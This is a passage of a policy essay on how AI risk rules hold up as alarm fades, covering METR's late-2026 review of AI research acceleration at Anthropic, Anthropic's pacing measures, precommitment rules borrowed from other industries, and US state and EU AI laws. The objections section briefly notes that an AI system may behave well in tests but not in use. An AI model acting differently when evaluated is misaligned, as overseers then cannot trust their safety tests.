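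Then, on 5 November, METR published two documents about the speed of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range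 as about 1.3 to 3 times.

Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That fear is reasonable if one worries about a race, but the removal means outsiders have to trust METR's summary of evidence they can't see. METR says much of that evidence could be read in several ways.

### A threshold declared early

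On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet its threshold for AI-accelerated research, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, five days after METR's assessment, the company declared in an amended prospectus for its planned public share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based the decision on how capable it expected later models to be and how fast its work was advancing overall, and not on observations of its current models.

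METR's figures suggest why the company might distinguish the two. By Bot Mutiny's account, METR put the rise in benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. The part of the speed-up due to AI is then roughly

1 + 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 1.7

which is close to a doubling but short of it. METR compared the present with 2024 and 2025, however, while the policy's yardstick is the slower progress of 2018 to 2024.

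This is the best evidence against drift at Anthropic. A drifting organization waits until someone proves the danger, but Anthropic announced that it had crossed a threshold before its current models clearly had. Another explanation is that a company selling shares has a strong legal reason to disclose bad news early. Outside scrutiny may also have helped, although the company had already written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

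But crossing the line now obliges Anthropic to do much less than before. Under its 2025 policy, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress required at least enough security to stop a hostile state from stealing the model. Anthropic defined that acceleration by much the same test, two years of progress in one. In the February 2026 version, the company promises ambitious security research, better logging of its own work, tests of its models' behaviour and a report with outside review. It promises to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build an equally capable model, or when all of its competitors have made a strong case for their own safety. The first is unlikely because rivals are so close, and the second depends on what those rivals do.

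### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic then slowed down a little anyway. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced the company's own measures. It put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It will also wait 14 days after training each record-setting model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. He still opposes a pause, which he thinks would let authoritarian states build the technology first.

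No rule forced either step, so it is hard to call them drift. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI development to estimate their effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The company's researchers lose the use of one new model for a while, but they keep working and developing ideas. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

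The 14-day wait does more, provided Anthropic keeps to it with every new model. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Researchers lose little while they wait because they can use the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates agree largely because they share a forecasting model, and the exact numbers deserve little weight because nothing close to these outcomes has been observed. It is more believable that the delay would be a matter of weeks, whereas Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

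Reactions ranged from polite to scornful. Lifland called the package a step in the right direction and wants the United States to pause AI research and seek a deal with China. The statistician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that the new offer was equivalent to slowing the car from 90 km/h to 85.

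Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a more practical objection when Anthropic announced some temporary changes of pace at the start of September. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs pacing that outsiders can predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." The objection also applies to the November measures, because Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment and Anthropic can end it at any time.

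## Rules that do not depend on alarm

Steven Adler asked AI companies to bind themselves in a predictable way. Other industries have tried to do this for decades, with at least seven kinds of rule. Each makes action depend on a date, a measurement or a text written beforehand, so action doesn't have to wait until enough people are worried.

### Yearly reports against a fixed baseline

The mildest rule requires someone to publish the same measurement every year and compare it with a fixed baseline year. Readers then see the whole rise instead of the smaller one a moving baseline would show. Denmark's yearly tests of farm bacteria work this way.

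After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US Congress made factories report each year how much of about 300 toxic chemicals they released. The law did not require them to release less. Newspapers ranked the worst polluters, and reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Part of that fall happened only on paper, because factories estimated their own figures and could reclassify their waste. Other pollution laws were also getting stricter during those years.

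Governments can also read a report and do nothing. Since 2008 an independent committee has told the British Parliament every year how far emissions have fallen since 1990. The government must reply but needn't follow the committee's advice. In 2024 the committee judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the cuts Britain needed by 2030.

No government publishes a yearly comparison of AI's abilities with those in a fixed baseline year. From 2028, New York will publish a yearly report on AI incidents under its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, but the act doesn't require a comparison with an earlier date.

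### Thresholds with a stated action

The clearest example of a threshold set in advance is probably the Maeslantkering, a storm barrier near Rotterdam. A computer forecasts the water level and closes the barrier if the forecast is more than three metres above normal, so no official has to decide that the storm is serious. The barrier closed at that level for the first time in December 2023, 26 years after it opened.

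Closing a gate takes hours, but building a higher sea wall takes decades, so planners need a threshold well before the danger. Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, explain how to set one:

1. Find the tipping point, meaning the conditions in which today's defences would stop meeting their goal.
2. Estimate the lead time, which is how long the next measure takes to study, approve and build.
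3. Count back from the tipping point by the lead time. That is the last moment to decide.
4. Choose signposts (things to measure) and a value of each that will give a signal before that moment.

Signposts of the cause, such as sea level, usually give the earliest signal. Signposts of the effect, such as flood damage, come later, but officials find them more convincing. The Dutch planners also looked for measures with less random variation. They track sea level globally as well as on the Dutch coast, where a trend is harder to see, and they count alarms at storm barriers, which happen more often than closures. In AI, test scores are signposts of the cause, and break-ins like those of July 2026 are signposts of the effect.

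England's plan for the Thames Estuary, first published in 2012, has the longest record of using triggers like these for a slow danger. The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. According to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the first full review moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and for choosing the barrier's successor from 2050 to 2040. The planners made these changes without a flood forcing them to. They now allow 30 years between choosing the successor and 2070, when it has to be working.

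But a trigger doesn't provide funding. The plan will cost about £16 billion, and an article from the engineering institution IET reports a funding gap. In the Netherlands, early signs that the sea might rise faster than planners had assumed led to more research but no change in the building schedule. That may have been the right response to a weak signal, but to outsiders it looks the same as putting off a decision. Haasnoot and colleagues also met officials who saw little need for a signal system because the Dutch plan already had a review every six years.

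AI companies' version of such a rule is the if-then commitment. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Companies can rewrite these commitments, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. The commitments are also hard to compare. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that OpenAI's "high" level for hacking depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm it would cause, so the same model could cross one threshold and not the other. Anthropic put off defining a hacking threshold in 2025 and dropped the category in February 2026.

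Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that every company would share. For hacking, they would estimate the expected yearly harm:

number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts of one kind a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If a model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the harm becomes

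2,000 × 0.03 × $5 million = $300 million

The model has added $200 million a year, and a regulator could set a limit on that number. The weakness is that the researchers chose most of the inputs by judgment, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to set a number.

One test for AI that speeds up AI research would measure progress, establish a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it. Whoever runs the test would have to freeze the baseline. If they recalculated the trend every year from recent results, fast progress would soon count as normal, and the threshold would drift as people's memories do.

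### The year each rule acts

Suppose an AI capability score starts at 100 and rises by 10 points a year. At 160 the systems become dangerous, and safeguards take two years to build.

Under a threshold rule, work on the safeguards starts when the score reaches 160 − (10 × 2) = 140, in year 4. The safeguards are ready in year 6, when the score reaches 160.

Under a demand rule, the work starts when the public insists on it. Suppose people compare today's AI with the AI of two years ago and insist on action when the gap exceeds 29 points. If AI improves by a steady 10 points a year, the gap stays at 20 and they never insist. If progress doubles to 20 points a year from year 5, the gap grows by 10 points a year and passes 29 shortly before year 6.

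| What happens | Score reaches 160 | Threshold rule: starts, ready | Demand rule: starts, ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | Year 6 | Year 4, year 6 | Never |
| Progress doubles from year 5 | Year 5.5 | Year 4, year 6 | Year 6, year 8 |
| Steady progress, shocking accident in year 3 | Year 6 | Year 4, year 6 | Year 3, year 5 |

The threshold rule is half a year late when progress speeds up, because it was set for the old pace. Planning for 20 points a year would have put the trigger at 120, which is reached in year 2. But if progress then stayed steady, the safeguards would be ready two years before they were needed. The demand rule is faster when an accident happens at the right time, so a country could sensibly use both rules.

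The example assumes that the public reacts only to recent change. American polls on AI fit that assumption poorly, since about half the public has been more concerned than excited about AI since 2023. For AI, the wait between public concern and a law may be longer than the wait for public concern. The threshold rule shortens the wait for a law too, but only if lawmakers have already agreed on what happens at 140.

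### A standing scientific assessment

Standing expert panels can report on a danger on a fixed schedule, as the Montreal Protocol's do. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. An interim version came out in 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with short updates in between because yearly reports were too slow. It describes the evidence but makes no policy recommendations. Governments do not have to respond to it, whereas parties to the Montreal Protocol must review their controls after each ozone assessment. Nobody has shown that the report changed a law, though it is still new.

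Under the European Union's AI Act, a scientific panel can formally alert the European Commission that a particular model is dangerous, and the Commission may then investigate.

An assessment body can also delay action if officials treat its next report as a reason to wait. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public bodies can't wait for definitive proof of every risk, and should act on the best evidence they have, state what they don't know, watch the results and revise. Climate scientists have published full assessments since 1990, and emissions rose for most of that time.

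### Reviews that can only tighten

A ratchet is a scheduled review that may make a rule stricter but never looser. Since 1987 US law has barred the Energy Department from weakening efficiency standards for household appliances, and since 2007 the department has had to review each standard every six years. A typical new American refrigerator uses about a quarter of the electricity of one from the mid-1970s. Better technology would have cut some of that use anyway, but the biggest drops came around the dates of new standards.

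The ratchet has slipped in two ways. Officials missed their deadlines, and by 2005 they were years late on standards for 22 products, so a group of states sued. They also changed definitions. The law limits a showerhead to 2.5 gallons a minute, but in 2020 the department ruled that each nozzle on a shower fitting counted as a separate showerhead, so a fitting with three nozzles could use 7.5 gallons a minute. The next administration reversed this, and in 2025 President Trump ordered the department to change the definition again.

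AI companies' reviews of their safety frameworks have no ratchet to stop them from weakening commitments. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of 12 companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Someone who read only the companies' own accounts of the revisions would have missed 64% of the significant changes by a strict standard and 30% by a lenient one. By the strict standard, they would have missed 70% of the changes that weakened commitments and 52% of those that strengthened them.

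These figures need some caution. A language model from Anthropic's Claude family first coded the documents, which included Anthropic's own, and no person other than Zhu independently checked its coding. Zhu also counted a commitment as weaker if it became stricter in one way and looser in another. Some of the changes counted as weakening may be improvements. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes, outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening without a record of changes and the reasons for them. Its example is the AI company xAI, which between February and August 2025 dropped its commitment to outside testing of safeguards.

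### Incident reports and independent investigation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew misread an instruction about when to descend and flew into a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but no one warned TWA's.

The US government responded in 1976 with a confidential reporting system for near misses, run by NASA rather than the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and the regulator usually waives the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an honest mistake. After a crash, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates and publishes its findings in full. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar reporting system and investigative agency for AI, because warnings could then bypass managers who have a deadline to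 meet, and the investigators would be independent of the companies and the regulator.

Flying has become far safer since the 1970s. It is hard to say how much of that came from reporting, since engines, radar and training improved as well.

A reporting system can also collect warnings that nobody adds up. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that over the previous three years or so, airliners and helicopters had passed close to each other near the airport 15,214 times, 85 of them very close. The records existed, but no rule required anyone to act when the count reached a certain level. Incident reports therefore work better with a threshold that requires action.

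Few countries have anything similar for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. No country has an equivalent of a crash investigator for AI. Outside researchers examined the Hugging Face break-in for six days, by agreement with OpenAI.

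### Permission before release

In 1937 a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required drug companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. If the agency did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

In 1960 the FDA gave the application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, to a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey. At the time, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object by a deadline. Kelsey thought the safety data poor and kept returning the application as incomplete, which reset the deadline each time. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States. Congress changed the law in 1962, and companies have since needed the agency's approval before selling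 a new drug.

Requiring permission before sale also delays useful drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after 1962, with little sign that the missing ones were bad. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun earlier and had also occurred in other countries. Patients who die waiting for a drug are much harder to identify than those a bad drug kills, so regulators tend to be too careful. A permission rule can also weaken when companies approve their own products, as when Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf.

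For AI, Barkett and colleagues suggest releasing systems in stages. A company would need positive evidence of safety to move to the next stage, and the people with the power to stop a release would not answer to the people who want to ship it. On the night before Challenger's launch, NASA's managers instead wanted engineers to prove that launching was unsafe.

### Laws drafted in advance

Policy windows close quickly, so a bill that already exists has an advantage. California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as following the stricter bill. SB 53 covers the same subject but drops some of the duties.

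New York did much the same after Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. She signed on condition that legislators amend it, and complained that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The original law covered companies according to how much they spent on computing. *New York's RAISE Act* (Loring, 2026) reports that the agreed changes replaced that test with a revenue threshold of $500 million, lowered the penalties and set up an oversight office. Hochul signed the changes in March 2026, nine months before the law was due to take effect.

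A crisis makes it easier to pass whatever bills are ready, good or bad. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and the act included some surveillance powers that legislators had earlier rejected. People who prepare bills to pass after an AI disaster should expect their opponents to do the same.

### AI law in December 2026

The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they place most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table groups these laws and the EU's AI Act by how they are designed.

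| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the main duties from 2028 | In stages since 2025 |
| Danger thresholds | Company sets its own | Company sets its own | Company sets its own | Extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Review of company's rules | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | Company sends updates to regulator |
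| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Deadline depends on severity |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 | Outside testing in some cases |
| Permission before release | No | No, but company must file its details | No, but company must file its details | Checks on high-risk uses, postponed |

Under the state laws, the company writes its own thresholds and the state punishes it for breaking them. Under the RAISE Act, a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2% of its revenue. It can instead change the framework, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that readers need a full list of the changes as well as the reasons for them.

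California's law also covers models that a company uses only internally. According to the California Legislature, large developers must send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and members of the public can also report incidents. Incident reports are due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings.

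New York comes closest to requiring a permit. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the details the law lists for that statement are names, addresses, owners and contacts, and none concern safety.

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, the fee can't depend on the result, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audit checks whether the company complied with the law, so a company with a weak safety framework could pass. Latham & Watkins also expect few firms to have both the technical skill and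 the independence to do the work.

The federal government has no binding rule of this kind. President Joe Biden's 2023 order made developers of the largest models share safety test results, but President Trump revoked the federal requirements in January 2025 (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, though PBS News reports that taking part is voluntary. He had been due to sign a broader version in May, but reportedly held back after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the reviews to build on tests that a federal standards centre already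 runs under voluntary agreements with the main developers.

The EU's AI Act shows that a legislature can move its own deadlines. Before selling AI for uses such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, a provider must check, usually itself, that the system meets a list of requirements. Those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment in force from 27 July postponed them, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. There was a real reason for the delay, since the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, but industry had also lobbied hard for it. The separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

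Two American proposals, neither of which is law, would make delay the default. Dario Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, together with outside testing and government power to block risky training. The wait alone resembles the 1938 drug law, because the company can go ahead when the wait ends. The power to block would bring the proposal closer to the 1962 law. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and any system with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development in the meantime.

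### Objections to deciding in advance

**People rewrite thresholds or game them.** The companies and the EU rewrote theirs. Volkswagen gamed an emissions threshold by fitting cars with software that recognized the test and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test lasted. An AI test can mislead even if nobody is trying to cheat, since a system that behaves well in a test may not behave as well in use.

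Changes to a rule are still easier to notice when the rule was written down. If companies had never published their commitments, nobody could have measured how much those commitments had changed. Legislators could also require a delay, perhaps a year, before a looser rule takes effect. Anthropic then couldn't have relaxed its security rule eight days before first applying it. A determined legislature can still change any rule, but it has to do so in public.

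**Rules written early can target the wrong risk.** The state laws, for example, use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about a twenty-seventh of that in three years, and the laws will no longer cover it even though its abilities are unchanged. A rule can also cover too much. The magazine Reason argued in November that the "precursor" traits in the superintelligence bill would make today's AI systems illegal.

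The usual reply is to commit to a procedure and let the numbers change. New York's office must recommend updates to the law in its yearly report. Letting the numbers change conflicts with the ratchet, because a rule that can only tighten can't be corrected if it was too strict. The Thames planners, for example, found in their review that they had projected a loss of 1,200 hectares of tidal habitat when the right figure was 598. Ratchets suit dangers that people already understand, such as CFCs, and people don't yet understand the dangers of AI that well.

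**Constant alerts cause fatigue.** Studies have found that between 72% and 99% of hospital monitor alarms are false, and nurses learn to ignore them. NASA's more than 3,000 waivers had a similar effect. Under the laws in New York and Illinois, every large developer will send the state a summary of its internal risks four times a year, and officials may soon stop reading them closely. Haasnoot and colleagues want reliable signals, with few false or missed alarms, that are connected to someone whose job is to respond. A few triggers that each start an action probably work better than many that only produce a document.

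**Unneeded alarm can do harm.** In 1976 American officials feared a swine flu pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. The pandemic never came, several hundred people developed a paralysing illness after the injection, and the government stopped the programme. A mistaken pause in AI development could delay medical research, and it would be hard to reverse politically because the people harmed by the delay might never know it.

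How much a false trigger matters depends on the burden of responding. Suppose a trigger is wrong four times out of five. Following it every time is still worthwhile if the harm prevented the one time it is right is more than five times the burden of a single response. An audit or a few weeks' wait easily meets that test for a serious danger, while a ban on a whole technology may not. The Dutch practice of responding to an early signal with research and a strong one with construction follows the same logic.

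### Which designs have been tested

Permission and incident reporting have the longest records, in medicine and aviation, but each country's new rules covered all its airlines or drug companies at once, so researchers have no group without the rules to compare them with. For yearly reporting, there are figures from before and after the rules began, but some of the reductions may exist only on paper. The evidence for ratchets comes mostly from appliances, where stricter rules also saved buyers money.

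Adaptive triggers have passed a smaller test. The Thames review moved the plan's dates without a disaster to prompt it, but the plan's largest decision is not due until 2040. Laws drafted in advance are the hardest to judge, because historians remember the drafts that passed and hardly anyone counts the ones that were never enacted.

Almost none of the rules for AI have been tested. California's law is 11 months old, New York's and Illinois's haven't taken effect, and the EU postponed its checks on high-risk uses. Company thresholds have led to stricter safeguards on some models, but no threshold is publicly known to have stopped a company from training a model. Zhu measured how the companies' documents changed, but nobody has measured whether the documents made any model safer.

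These rules can keep working after people stop worrying, but most were adopted only after a disaster caused alarm. Bhopal led to the chemical reports, the TWA crash to the reporting system, and poisoned medicine and thalidomide to the two drug laws.
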